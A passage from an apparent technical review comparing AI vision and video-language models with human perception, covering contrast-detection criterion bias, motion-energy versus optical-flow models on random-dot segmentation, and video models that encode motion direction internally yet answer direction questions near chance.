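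A threshold at 50% "yes" depends on both the model's sensitivity and its criterion, meaning how readily it answers "yes". Separating the two requires the rate of false alarms, which are "yes" answers to blank images. The images included blanks, since the contrasts start at 0, but Hernández-Cámara and colleagues report neither a false-alarm rate nor d′. Their fitted curve cannot represent false alarms, because P(0), the probability of a "yes" at zero contrast, is 0 for any α and β.

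Suppose two models have identical vision, and the evidence for a pattern grows by one standard deviation of the noise for every 0.01 of contrast. One model is cautious and answers "yes" only when the evidence is at least two standard deviations above the average for a blank. The other is more willing to say "yes" and needs only one standard deviation.

| | Cautious model | Willing model |
|---|---|---|
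| "Yes" to blank images | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Contrast for 50% "yes" | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Sensitivity from "yes" answers | 50 | 100 |
| Contrast for 75% correct in a forced choice | 0.0095 | 0.0095 |
| Sensitivity from the forced choice | 105 | 105 |

In the forced choice between a blank and a patterned image, the model only needs to compare the two amounts of evidence, so its criterion for "yes" does not affect the result. The difference between two noisy amounts has a standard deviation √2 times that of either amount, so the proportion correct is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This proportion reaches 75% at a d′ of 0.95 for both models. A model may still be biased toward the first or the second image, so each pair should appear in both orders.

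In this example, the criterion multiplies sensitivity by the same factor at every frequency, which changes the height of the CSF but not its shape. The correlations in the earlier table are therefore more trustworthy than the errors. But a model could also distort the shape by applying the word "pattern" more readily to coarse blobs than to fine grain, or the reverse.

Other experiments show that such models' criteria shift easily. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested language models on judgements about texts and found that changing the order of the answer options shifted the criterion by 0.78 standard deviations on average, and d′ by only 0.16. A criterion shift of 0.78 would raise the cautious model's measured sensitivity from 50 to 82 without any change in its vision.

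Models also differ from each other in their criteria. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports values from −1.10 for Claude Opus 4.8, which labelled most portraits as AI-generated, to +1.45 for Llama 4 Maverick, which labelled most as real. People in their 20s to 60s had criteria close to 0.

LLaVA-1.5 may have a strong tendency to say "yes", which would produce both its relatively stable answers across wordings and its error in height, the smallest of any model tested. Its answers to the blank images would show whether it has this tendency. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which asks models whether two photographs show the same animal, reports d′ and the criterion separately to distinguish sensitivity from response bias.

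### Contrast steps and pixel levels

The 160 contrast levels are about 0.005 apart, and the lowest level above zero corresponds to a sensitivity of 199. If a model answers "no" to every blank and "yes" to everything else, its threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 0.005. The data then show only that its sensitivity is at least 199, and any higher figure comes from the fitted curve.

The test also has poor resolution well below that limit, because the next levels correspond to sensitivities of 99, 66 and 50. If the errors near 132 reflect the height of the human curve, the test covers the range around its peak with only one or two levels, while 140 levels cover sensitivities below 10. If the levels were spaced by a constant ratio, 160 of them could cover contrasts from 0.001 to 0.8 in steps of about 4%.

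Finer steps would help only if the image format can store them. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues do not specify the bit depth of their images or how they converted luminance to pixel values. With an 8-bit image, which has 256 levels, and the 400 cd/m² display that Cai and colleagues assumed, one level changes the luminance by about 2.3% at a background of 40 cd/m². Rounding would then erase any grating with a contrast below about 1%, so the test could not measure sensitivities above about 90. On a display with a maximum of 80 cd/m², one level would change the luminance by about 1.2%.

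Filtered noise survives rounding somewhat better than a grating if the noise's contrast is defined by its standard deviation, because its most extreme pixels differ from the mean by much more than that. But the remaining noise forms patches with hard edges, which add unintended frequencies. Fractional pixel values, which Cai and colleagues used, would avoid this, but they can't be given to a closed model that accepts only ordinary image files.

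### Tests on newer models

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, used a forced choice to test contrast discrimination. They showed models two patches of filtered noise side by side, with an average contrast of 0.28, and asked which had the higher contrast. The models answered with one of two letters, which swapped sides on half of the trials so that a bias toward one letter could not be mistaken for a bias toward one side.

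The first column of figures shows how much more contrast the right-hand patch needs for the model to pick it half of the time. The second shows the additional contrast needed for the model to pick it 75% of the time, calculated from the fitted curves.

| Model | Advantage needed for 50% | Further difference for 75% | Further difference relative to 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.010 | 0.050 | 18% |
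| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.019 | 0.044 | 16% |
| Gemma 4 12B | −0.043 | 0.019 | 7% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 3% |

Gemma 4 is more than twice as precise as Gemma 3, but also more biased. According to its fitted curve, it picks the right-hand patch about 92% of the time when the two contrasts are equal. The forced-choice test can measure this bias separately from precision.

Kumaran and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which is also one of the eight models in the CSF study, had a strong bias towards "yes" when asked whether an object was present or two counts were equal. Swapping the letters did not remove the bias. The model's low sensitivity in the CSF study suggests that the bias does not extend to every question.

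They also measured how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other, using the scores from which it selects its next word. Researchers could do the same for the question about patterns, and calculate how often a patterned image gets a higher score for "yes" than a blank one does. This would remove the effect of the criterion without changing the question.

At a contrast of 0.28, the patches are easy to see, so these results do not show how faint a pattern the models can detect. Other tests from 2026 leave that open as well:

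- *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested consumer versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini on the orientation of eye-chart symbols. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 97%, with four possible answers.
- *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) compared models' ratings of visible contrast with a human scale. The rank correlation was 0.86 for Qwen, 0.79 for Gemini and 0.54 for Claude and Grok. The p-values imply only about seven images, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.
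- *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) put five small open models in simulated fog, which lowers contrast. At a visibility of about 2 metres, accuracy was at chance, but four of the models still had an average internal confidence of 0.68 to 0.84.
- Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, tested eight models on visual questions that people find easy. GPT-6-Astra did best, with at least one correct answer in three attempts on 65.6% of the questions. They had removed questions that models already answered reliably, and none of their seven categories is contrast detection.

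So no one seems to have measured a CSF for the leading models of 2026 yet. Doing so would require controlling the models' tools as well as their images, because a model that can run code could find a faint pattern by analysing the pixel values.

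## Segmenting objects from moving dots: optical flow models against a motion energy model

A camouflaged animal is hard to see until it moves. Its parts then move together against the background, and people see them as one object. Gestalt psychologists called this grouping principle common fate. Random-dot films can isolate it, because motion can be the only thing that distinguishes an object's dots from those around them.

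*Object segmentation from common fate* (Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge, 2024) used such films to compare 40 optical flow models from computer vision with a 1998 motion energy model of neurons in MT. More than half of the flow models found objects in ordinary video more accurately than the motion energy model did, but all 40 were less accurate than it was on moving dots.

### Matching frames or filtering films

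Optical flow is a map of each pixel's displacement from one frame to the next. An optical flow network extracts features from two frames, finds the features in the second that best match those at each position in the first, and outputs the displacements. PWC-Net starts with a coarse match and refines it at finer scales, RAFT repeatedly corrects a single detailed map, and GMFlow and FlowFormer++ use transformers.

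Matching works well on textured surfaces, where a small region looks different from its neighbours. But one dot looks like any other, so a dot in the first frame has many equally good matches in the second.

A motion energy model treats the film as a block with two dimensions of space and one of time, instead of matching one frame to the next. If the frames of a drifting grating are stacked in order, the stripes slant through the stack, and the slant gives their speed. A filter with the same slant responds strongly to that motion.

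### One grating through a motion energy unit

Simoncelli and Heeger (1998) built the model in *A Model of Neuronal Responses in Visual Area MT* from such filters. For example, a simplified unit might cover eight pixels and eight frames, while a vertical grating with one cycle every eight pixels drifts rightward at one pixel per frame.

1. Subtract the mean brightness from each pixel and divide by it. At position x and time t, this leaves c · sin(2π(x − t)/8 + φ), where c is the contrast and φ the phase.
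2. Multiply these 64 values by a first filter, sin(2π(x − t)/8), and add up the products. Do the same with a second filter, cos(2π(x − t)/8), which is a quarter of a cycle away. The totals are 32c · cos φ and 32c · sin φ.
3. Square the two totals and add them. The result, 1,024c², is the motion energy, and it does not depend on the phase.
4. Divide the energy by the summed energy of all units in the neighbourhood plus a constant.

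With a phase of 60°, a constant of 64 and no other active units, the results are:

| Grating | First filter | Second filter | Energy | Normalised response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightward, contrast 1 | 16 | 27.7 | 1,024 | 0.94 |
| Rightward, contrast 0.5 | 8 | 13.9 | 256 | 0.80 |
| Leftward, contrast 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stationary, contrast 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two filters are a moving version of the pair that detected a vertical grating at any phase in the orientation task. The last step makes the response depend less on contrast, so halving the contrast cuts the energy by three quarters but the response by only 15%.

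The published model has filters with 28 different slants at every position. The filters fade towards their edges, so they also respond weakly to speeds and directions similar to the ones they are tuned to. Simoncelli and Heeger average each filter's squared positive outputs over neighbouring positions instead of combining two phases. This has a similar effect, because a grating's phase changes from place to place.

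### From stripes to a whole pattern

A unit like this cannot measure how a whole pattern moves. Through a small window, only the motion of stripes at right angles to their length is visible, because sliding them along their length doesn't change the view. This is called the aperture problem. If a pattern moves at speed v, the stripes within it that drift at an angle θ to its direction move at v · cos θ. For example, in a pattern that moves right at two pixels per frame, vertical stripes drift at two pixels per frame, and stripes that drift at 60° to the pattern's direction move at one pixel per frame.

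The model's second stage represents MT. Each unit in this stage adds the outputs of first-stage units that fit one velocity and subtracts the outputs of those that conflict with it. The model then squares and normalises the totals again.

A rigidly moving field of dots is a sum of gratings that are all consistent with one velocity, so it strongly activates the MT unit tuned to that velocity without the model having to identify individual dots. Dots that jump at random spread their energy evenly over all velocities. A unit's response therefore rises almost in proportion to coherence, as it does in real MT neurons. However, most real neurons respond somewhat at 0% coherence, while the model's units stay at their resting level.

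Simoncelli and Heeger set the model's constants by hand so that its responses resembled recordings from neurons. The model's New York University web page describes it as a model of steady responses to uniform stimuli, so Tangemann and colleagues were using it well outside its original purpose when they used it to help find an object's outline.

### One segmentation network for every motion model

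Tangemann and colleagues froze the weights of each motion model and trained a segmentation network from scratch on its output to label every pixel as object or background. The network had the same design for every motion model. This readout is more elaborate than the linear ones in earlier tests because it has to combine information across positions and scales.

The training set had 901 computer-rendered videos, each showing a scanned everyday object moving in front of a moving background. The test set had another 100 videos with different objects and backgrounds. For each test video, Tangemann and colleagues also made a version with 500 dots that followed the true motion in the original, each lasting eight frames. An ideal motion model would give the same output for both versions. Neither the motion models nor the segmentation networks were trained on dots.

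The score is the overlap between the predicted region P and the true region T:

IoU = (area in both P and T) / (area in P, T or both)

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If P and T are the same size and share three quarters of their area, the score is 0.75/1.25, or 0.60. Labelling the whole frame as background scores 0, and labelling it all as object scores the fraction of the frame that the object fills.

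### The reversal

The 40 flow models are versions of a few architectures with different training data. These are the scores for some of them:

| Motion model | Ordinary video | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Motion energy | 0.759 | 0.600 |
| GMFlow (best flow model on dots) | 0.885 | 0.381 |
| FlowNet2 SD | 0.828 | 0.377 |
| PWC-Net | 0.729 | 0.347 |
| RAFT | 0.886 | 0.132 |
| FlowFormer++ (best on ordinary video) | 0.908 | 0.092 |

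Twenty-two of the 40 flow models beat the motion energy model on ordinary video, but on dots the best of them scores more than 0.2 below it. Greater accuracy on ordinary video does not fully explain this gap, because PWC-Net scores slightly lower than the motion energy model there and its score still drops much more on dots. Across all 40, the two scores are nearly unrelated (r = −0.15, calculated from the published scores). Architecture matters more to the dot score, as no version of RAFT, FlowFormer++ or GMA, an extension of RAFT, scores above 0.154, while several older networks exceed 0.3.

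A low score could mean that the flow model lost the object's motion, or that it kept the motion in a form that a segmentation network trained on ordinary video could not use. In the published examples, the flow maps that many of the models produce for dots show no trace of the object, which supports the first explanation for those models. The maps from FlowNet2 and PWC-Net are noisy but roughly show where the object is, so a segmentation network trained on dots might do better with them.

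Tangemann and colleagues also tested whether the flow models did worse on dots because they receive only two frames, while the motion energy model receives nine. They gave many of the flow models nine frames by calculating the flow from the middle frame to each of the other eight. Scores on ordinary video mostly improved, but the best score on dots was only 0.221. This method can help only to a limited extent, because many dots have disappeared between frames that are four steps apart. To test whether a more powerful segmentation network would solve the problem, they used OCLR, a published system that combines RAFT with a larger segmentation network. It scored 0.838 on ordinary video but only 0.026 on dots.

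### People on the same dots

It is hard to measure directly which region a person sees as an object, so Tangemann and colleagues asked people to identify shapes. Participants watched a one-second film in which a random shape, visible only through the motion of its dots, crossed the screen. They then saw two shapes and chose the one that had appeared, so they had to remember the shape as well as segment it. Thirteen people took part, and the results exclude one whose eyesight was too poor. Each had 20 practice trials and 500 test trials.

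The models received the same films, and each model's choice was the shape that overlapped more with its predicted region. People outperformed every flow model, and many of these models were close to chance (50%). The motion energy model did slightly better than the average person and about as well as the best participants.

Tangemann and colleagues also plotted psychometric functions against the number of informative dots, which lie inside one of the two shapes but not both. Only the motion energy model matched people's performance, especially at intermediate numbers.

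People and the model could be equally accurate but use different methods. Participants had to remember a shape, and several reported accidental key presses, while the model had neither source of error. A person's motion system could therefore be better than the model's and still produce the same score.

### What training does to the filters

The motion energy model can be written as a convolutional network, so Tangemann and colleagues could also train its weights on the ordinary videos. In this table, "filters" means the weighted sums at each stage.

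| First-stage filters | MT filters | Ordinary video | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.759 | 0.600 |
| Original | Adjusted by training | 0.776 | 0.563 |
| Adjusted by training | Adjusted by training | 0.804 | 0.468 |
| Learned from scratch | Learned from scratch | 0.660 | 0.052 |

Adjusting the filters improved the model's performance on ordinary video but worsened it on dots. Learning them from scratch almost eliminated its ability to segment dots. The model's success therefore depends on filters designed from theory and knowledge of neurons instead of learned from ordinary video, and not on its architecture alone.

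Tangemann and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the model. Removing the blurring that pools neighbouring positions lowered the score on dots from 0.600 to 0.421 but raised the score on ordinary video to 0.801. Removing normalisation lowered both scores, to 0.018 on dots and 0.400 on ordinary video. Replacing the squaring with a cut-off at zero changed the score on dots only slightly in the MT stage (0.609) and moderately in the first stage (0.536).

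### Are unfamiliar stimuli a fair test?

The flow models were trained on material such as rendered objects and street scenes, which look nothing like random dots. They may therefore have failed only because the dots were unfamiliar, and training on dots might fix this. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes agents trained on the dot-direction task itself, with a reward for each correct answer. Tangemann and colleagues instead tested how well what a network learns from ordinary video transfers to dots.

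The main reply is that people transfer this ability without training. The shape task is imperfect evidence for this, because its participants had 20 practice trials and some were trained vision scientists. *Appearance-free Action Recognition* (Kumar and Giese, 2026) provides better evidence. Its 22 participants watched four ordinary videos of each of five actions, including push-ups and lunges. They then named the actions in new ordinary videos and in two kinds of film that preserved only the motion, one made of dense noise and the other of 500 dots with the same eight-frame lifetime. They received no feedback during these tests.

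People answered correctly on 78.7% of the dot films, where guessing would give 20%. The half who saw the dot films before the noise films still scored 77.1%. However, everyone had already seen the ordinary versions of the same clips, so memory may have helped a little.

This reply is convincing on whether flow networks are good models of human motion perception. It does not show that matching frames is a worse method than filtering video, because a motion energy network that learned its filters from ordinary video also failed on dots. Evolution and years of experience have also shaped human vision, and Tangemann and colleagues leave open how much of the human ability is learned.

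### A case where flow does better

Kumar and Giese also tested models on these films, and their results complicate the reversal. Their main model has one pathway for appearance and another for motion. The motion pathway uses a classical flow algorithm from 2003 with no learned features. Its output passes through a "coherence gate", which suppresses motion that differs from the motion around it. The gate treats each flow direction in a 9 × 9 neighbourhood as an arrow of length 1 and averages the arrows. The average has length 1 if all the arrows point the same way and is close to 0 if their directions are random. If three quarters point right and one quarter left, the length is 0.5. The gate sets values below 0.3 to zero and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 becomes 0.29.

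All the models trained only on ordinary videos:

| Observer | Ordinary video | Dense noise | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.989 | 0.840 | 0.787 |
| Classical flow with gate | 0.948 | 0.684 | 0.643 |
| Classical flow without gate | 0.964 | 0.607 | 0.335 |
| Motion energy | 0.946 | 0.668 | 0.245 |
| Appearance pathway only | 0.955 | 0.249 | 0.197 |

People saw 75 clips of each kind, selected to be neither too easy nor too hard, so the gap between people and models is approximate.

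The motion energy version used the same Simoncelli and Heeger model that had succeeded at segmentation, but it was barely above chance on dots. It had no gate, so the fairest comparison is with ungated flow, which did only somewhat better (0.335 against 0.245). Most of the full model's advantage comes from the gate. The motion energy version did well on dense noise, so its low score on dots seems to be due to their being sparse and repeatedly disappearing and reappearing.

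Together, the two studies suggest that a fixed method of estimating motion transfers to dots better than a learned one, but that performance also depends on the task and the later processing. A motion model can help find an object in a dot film without helping to recognize what a moving body is doing.

### Networks that learn motion energy filters

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) took another approach in *Modelling Human Visual Motion Processing with Trainable Motion Energy Sensing*, building a network with 256 motion energy units. Training could change properties such as a unit's preferred speed and direction, but each filter remained a Gabor patch that drifts over time. A second stage repeatedly combines the signals from places with similar motion, and the output is a flow map. The training data included drifting gratings, so good performance on gratings is not evidence that the network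 can handle kinds of stimuli it wasn't trained on.

Sun and colleagues compared their network with people's reports of the motion they saw in an animated film. They used a partial correlation, which measures how closely a model's errors match people's after removing the agreement that comes from both being close to the truth. Their network scored 0.57 and the standard RAFT scored 0.20. RAFT scored 0.43 when trained on the same material as their network. Much of the improvement therefore came from the training data.

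The network also reproduces an illusion that distinguishes filtering from matching. A grating with sharp-edged stripes is a sum of sine gratings at one, three, five and higher odd multiples of its frequency. If an experimenter removes the first and moves the rest rightward in steps of a quarter of the original grating's cycle, people see leftward motion. The strongest remaining grating is three times as fine, so each step moves it three quarters of its own cycle to the right, which looks the same as a quarter of a cycle to the left. The network's output also shows leftward motion, whereas flow models that match structures between frames do not show the reversal.

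Motion energy alone misses second-order motion, in which a change in contrast or texture moves but the average brightness does not. *Machine Learning Modeling for Multi-order Human Visual Motion Processing* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with a second channel that processes the film with five convolutional layers before calculating motion energy. Training on videos of glossy and transparent objects, whose reflections move differently from the objects, made this channel sensitive to second-order motion. After this training, the network's estimates correlated at 0.902 with people's reports. People's reports correlated at 0.983 with the true motion, compared with 0.102 for RAFT's estimates. The study tested only three people, two of whom were co-authors.

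Testing these networks on the dot films of Tangemann and colleagues would be useful, because limiting what training can change may preserve the ability to generalize to dots that unrestricted training destroyed.

*GenMatter* (Li, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how motion signals are grouped rather than on the filters. Its model represents a scene as points with positions and velocities, groups nearby points into small blobs, and groups the blobs into objects that each move almost rigidly. It finds a probable grouping by repeatedly resampling the assignments, without training on the task. In films where some dots moved rigidly and others flickered at random, its groupings followed those that people reported, and its groupings were less certain for films on which people disagreed. On ordinary video, the model relies on pretrained networks for each pixel's flow and depth.

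## Motion direction that video language models encode but do not report

Video language models are multimodal language models that take a series of frames instead of a single picture. In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave nine of them short clips of one object moving left, right, up or down. They tested each model for the direction of motion with a linear readout of its internal activity and with a multiple-choice question. The readouts were right on 75% to 98% of clips, but seven of the nine models did little better than guessing on the question.

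### A moving shape, measured twice

The stimuli are moving shapes rather than random dots. In the simplest set, a circle, triangle or square crosses a plain background in a straight line at constant speed. The set has 6,000 clips, 1,500 for each direction, and a model receives eight frames from each clip. Every frame shows the shape clearly, so a model can find the direction just by comparing an early position with a late one, which would not be enough with random dots. The clips therefore test whether a model can put a change of position into words, but they barely test whether it can pool weak motion signals.

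The question lists the four directions in shuffled order for each clip, so the letter of the correct answer varies. The readout is a single linear layer, trained on 70% of the clips and tested on the rest. Its input is the activity at the last position of the prompt, which the model uses to generate the first word of its answer.

| Model | Linear readout | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 97.8% | 66.6% |
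| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.8% | 45.1% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 95.3% | 27.6% |
| VideoLLaMA3-2B | 93.6% | 31.2% |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 91.1% | 31.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 90.8% | 28.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 90.5% | 25.6% |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 77.1% | 28.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 75.3% | 25.8% |

Guessing scores 25% in both columns, as does always choosing the same letter or direction. A model that recognises only whether the motion is horizontal or vertical can score 50% by always answering "right" for horizontal and "up" for vertical, without knowing the order of the frames. Of the nine models, only Qwen3-VL clearly exceeds 50%.

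Larger models sometimes do better. On the same clips, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL answered 69.5% correctly, but LLaVA-Video at the same size answered only 36.5% correctly. GPT-4o scored 46.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.1%. Outside researchers can't fit a readout to the last two models because their internal activity is not public.

### Where the direction gets lost

In a video language model, a vision encoder turns each frame into a grid of features. A small network called the projector converts these features into the form in which the language model receives words, and the language model then processes them together with the question. Lee and colleagues fitted readouts of motion direction at each stage of LLaVA-Video-7B. The readouts were 99.8% accurate at the encoder, 96.5% after the projector, 98.1% at the language model's positions for the frames, and 95.3% at the last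 position.

This encoder processes each frame separately, so it can record where the shape is but not how it moves. A readout that receives all the frames can compute the motion itself by subtracting the shape's earlier location from its later one. The figure for the last position is therefore better evidence than the encoder figure, because the model itself has to combine the shape's early and late locations there.

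To find out whether the language model could use this signal, Lee and colleagues applied its own output layer to the activity at every depth. This method, the "logit lens", needs no training:

predicted letter at layer ℓ = whichever of A, B, C and D scores highest in W · Norm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the activity at the last position in layer ℓ, Norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W holds the weights that turn activity into a score for each possible next word. The predicted letters stayed near chance, although a trained readout succeeded on the same activity. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model carries the direction but does not connect it to the correct answer, calling this a "direction binding gap".

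LLaVA-Video-7B scored 27.8% when the options were the direction words themselves and 19.7% when it answered freely, so the shuffled letters do not explain its low accuracy. The readouts stayed above 92%. Prompting helped little. The best combination, which labelled the edges of the picture and asked the model to reason step by step, reached 34.7%.

A shortage of relevant training examples is a more likely cause. Lee and colleagues estimate that at most 0.91% of the question-answer pairs in LLaVA-Video's main training set depend on the direction of motion. The true share is probably much lower, because GPT-4o labelled the pairs, and in a check on a similar data set, people agreed with only 19% of its "directional" labels.

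### Teaching the model to report direction

If practice is what the model lacks, training should close the gap. Lee and colleagues tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 100,000 questions about synthetic clips of simple shapes, leaving the vision encoder unchanged. They also tested a version with an additional training goal, DeltaDirect, which uses the average change in the projector's features from one frame to the next:

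δ_t = average over positions of (F_(t+1) − F_t)

A linear layer is trained to predict the object's direction from δ_t as a vector of length 1. For a shape that moves 3 pixels right and 4 up, the target is (0.6, 0.8). The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and true vectors. Lee and colleagues discard this layer after training, so the finished model runs exactly as before.

| Test clips | Guessing | Original | Tuned on questions | With DeltaDirect |
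|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes on plain backgrounds | 25% | 27.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Cut-out photographs of objects on plain backgrounds | 25% | 23.4% | 81.1% | 85.5% |
| Shapes on photographs | 25% | 26.9% | 75.3% | 86.1% |
| Cut-outs on photographs | 25% | 25.8% | 61.0% | 72.5% |
| Real videos | 39.7% | 43.1% | 58.6% | 64.5% |

The first row is the best evidence for their diagnosis, because the answers became almost perfect without any change to the encoder. The remedy works less well on real videos. Scores on general video tests stayed about the same or rose slightly, but the tuned model sometimes described motion that was not there, such as a hand "moving in a clockwise direction" over a sandwich.

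DeltaDirect improves results less reliably than the questions do. On mPLUG-Owl3-7B, the questions alone raised the average score over seven direction tests from 30.9% to 86.6%, and adding DeltaDirect lowered it to 85.2%.

Lee and colleagues attribute the lower scores on photographs to a weak signal. For each direction of motion, they averaged the model's activity over clips with that direction and subtracted the average over all clips. After tuning, the resulting vector for each direction pointed nearly the same way for every kind of clip, but in one late layer it was only half as long for cut-outs on photographs as for plain shapes. Stretching the signal to its usual length raised accuracy by up to 15.5 points. This shows that the vector influences the answer, but it is weaker evidence that a short vector causes the errors, because the researchers stretched the activity along the vector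 for the correct direction and so pushed the model towards the right answer.

Another of their results limits the claim that the original model encodes direction. When they trained a readout on the projector's output for plain shapes and tested it on cut-outs on photographs, it scored only 28.5%. A readout at that stage must be trained on similar clips to find the direction, so the model has no single code there for "leftward" that holds for any object and background.

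### Words and shapes in moving noise

Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, removed the cue that makes moving shapes easy. Their test, SpookyBench, has 451 videos of black and white noise, in which 210 contain a word, 184 an object and 57 a moving scene. For words and objects, the brightness at pixel (x, y) in frame t is

F_t(x, y) = N₁(x, y + vt) inside the shape, and N₂(x, y − vt) outside it

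N₁ and N₂ are two fixed noise patterns, v is the speed, and positions wrap around at the edge. The noise inside the shape slides one way and the noise outside slides the other way. A paused frame looks like noise throughout. As in the dot films of Tangemann and colleagues, viewers must find the object by common fate, but here they must also name it. Each region moves as a rigid whole, so the motion is not weak.

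Six people named 98% of the contents correctly. All 29 models scored 0%, with or without instructions to reason step by step. The newest models listed on the *Time Blindness* project page (2026) are Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, so the result does not cover the leading models of late 2026.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on somewhat newer models in *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*. They hid words, rotating objects and human actions in moving dots and offered six possible answers. Ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 17.0% and 20.9%. Guessing gives 16.7%, and people scored 99.6%. Without the background dots, the same models identified at least 94.5% of the words, so they could evidently read the words and use the answer format but could not separate the words from the background.

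Every model scored 0% on SpookyBench, but that score does not show how close any of them came. Answers are free-form, so guessing also scores about 0%, and a model that detects a vague outline scores the same as one that detects nothing. Upadhyay and colleagues also report that accuracy on words jumps from about 0% to 85.7% once a signal-to-noise measure passes 2.5 decibels, but they do not reconcile this with the 0% for every model.

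They attribute the failure to the models' architecture, mainly because training did not help. Two language models still scored 0% after tuning on up to 1,100 such videos. Two vision networks, V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3, could not learn to tell videos with a hidden shape from pure noise. With 100 training clips, they reached only about 52% on those same clips. But large networks can usually memorise a hundred labelled clips, whatever the clips contain, so this failure suggests a problem with the training settings and is poor evidence about architecture.

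In a better experiment, Upadhyay and colleagues supplied the missing step by calculating motion boundaries with a classical optical flow algorithm and drawing them onto the frames. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 0% to 51.5%, and GPT-4o's rose to 59.1%. The videos therefore contain the information needed to identify the shapes, and both models can often name a shape once its outline is visible in a still frame.

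### Too few frames or too little detail?

Most video language models process only some of a video's frames. *The Escalator Problem* (2025) gives the example of a model limited to 64 frames, which receives about one frame every five seconds of a five-minute video. At that rate, most motion is lost before the network processes the video.

Sampling too few frames cannot explain the failures on moving shapes, because the readout recovered the direction from activity produced by the same eight frames. Tuning LLaVA-Video-7B with 32 frames instead of eight lowered its average score on the direction tests from 70.4% to 62.4%.

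For moving noise, sampling is a more serious explanation, because people need many frames too. Upadhyay and colleagues showed three people the videos at reduced frame rates:

| Frames per second | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 0% | 12.8% | 59.4% | 95.0% | 95.6% |

The average SpookyBench video lasts 7.1 seconds, so a model that takes eight frames receives about one per second, a rate at which people also fail. Four models scored 0% at every rate up to 30 frames per second, but Upadhyay and colleagues do not specify how many of the average video's 213 frames at that top rate reached each network. Zhang and colleagues gave their models ten frames per second from videos that run at 30. People could name only 36% of the words in SpookyBench at ten frames per second, so the frame rate may explain part of the gap between people and models in Zhang and colleagues'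 newer test.

Other experiments show that sampling is not the whole explanation. In *What's the Catch?* (2026), models consistently detected when noise replaced one frame of a sequence, so they must have received that frame. But they were generally near chance at detecting when two consecutive frames had been swapped.

In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) spread the content of each frame over several frames, each showing about 19% of the picture in thin strips. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74% to 8%, even at 24 frames per second, while human accuracy barely fell. Placing the same masked frames side by side in one image restored most of the lost accuracy, so the models had trouble combining the pieces across time.

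Compression of the video files is an unlikely cause, because people and the optical flow algorithm both recovered the shapes. The models' own processing may remove more detail. V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3 received frames of 256 by 256 pixels. If each frame was the whole 960 by 540 picture scaled down, each new pixel averages about eight original ones, and noise with one-pixel specks loses nearly two thirds of its contrast. Some of the videos have larger specks, which keep more of their contrast.

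Some models also merge frames. Sethuraman and colleagues found that the first layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B combines neighbouring frames with almost identical filters, which averages them. The average is the same whichever frame comes first, so it cannot show which way the noise moved between them. A large moving shape is less affected because its position still changes from one pair of frames to the next.

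### One model, five results

Qwen2.5-VL-7B took part in three of these studies, and its results depend heavily on both the stimulus and the place where the experimenters took the answer:

| Task | Source of the answer | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a moving shape | Linear readout, last position | 95.8% | 25% |
| Direction of a moving shape | Multiple-choice answer | 45.1% | 25% |
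| Camera motion, four kinds | Linear readout, vision encoder | 39.3% | 25% |
| Camera motion, six kinds | Multiple-choice answer | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Word or object in moving noise | Free answer | 0% | About 0% |

Sethuraman and colleagues tested camera motion by moving or enlarging a static scene and asking whether the camera had panned, tilted or zoomed. Readouts from later stages scored only 32% to 37%. They conclude that the model never encodes camera motion in a linearly accessible form, so changing the language model's last layers could not recover it, although such changes could recover the direction of a single shape.

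Finding the cause of an error requires readouts at several stages as well as the model's answers. An evaluator who only asks questions would fail this model on both kinds of motion and miss that one failure is much easier to repair than the other. The model would pass on moving shapes if it were tested only with fitted readouts, even though it answers wrongly more than half of the time when a user asks about direction.

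SpookyBench records only the models' answers, so it is still unclear where the models lose the motion information in the noise. A linear readout from the vision encoder would not settle this, because detecting motion in noise, as in random dots, requires a nonlinear comparison between frames. Readouts from the language model's later layers would be more informative, because the network could have made that comparison by then.

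## What a readout score shows, and which controls it needs

The main tests differ in their stimuli, in how the experimenter obtains an answer, and in the yardsticks for judging the score.

| Study | Stimuli | Source of the answer | Baseline | Reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima and colleagues | Gratings, Gabor patches, moving dots | Linear readout of frozen features | Guessing | None | Orientation: 0.405 to 0.776 (guessing 0.125) |
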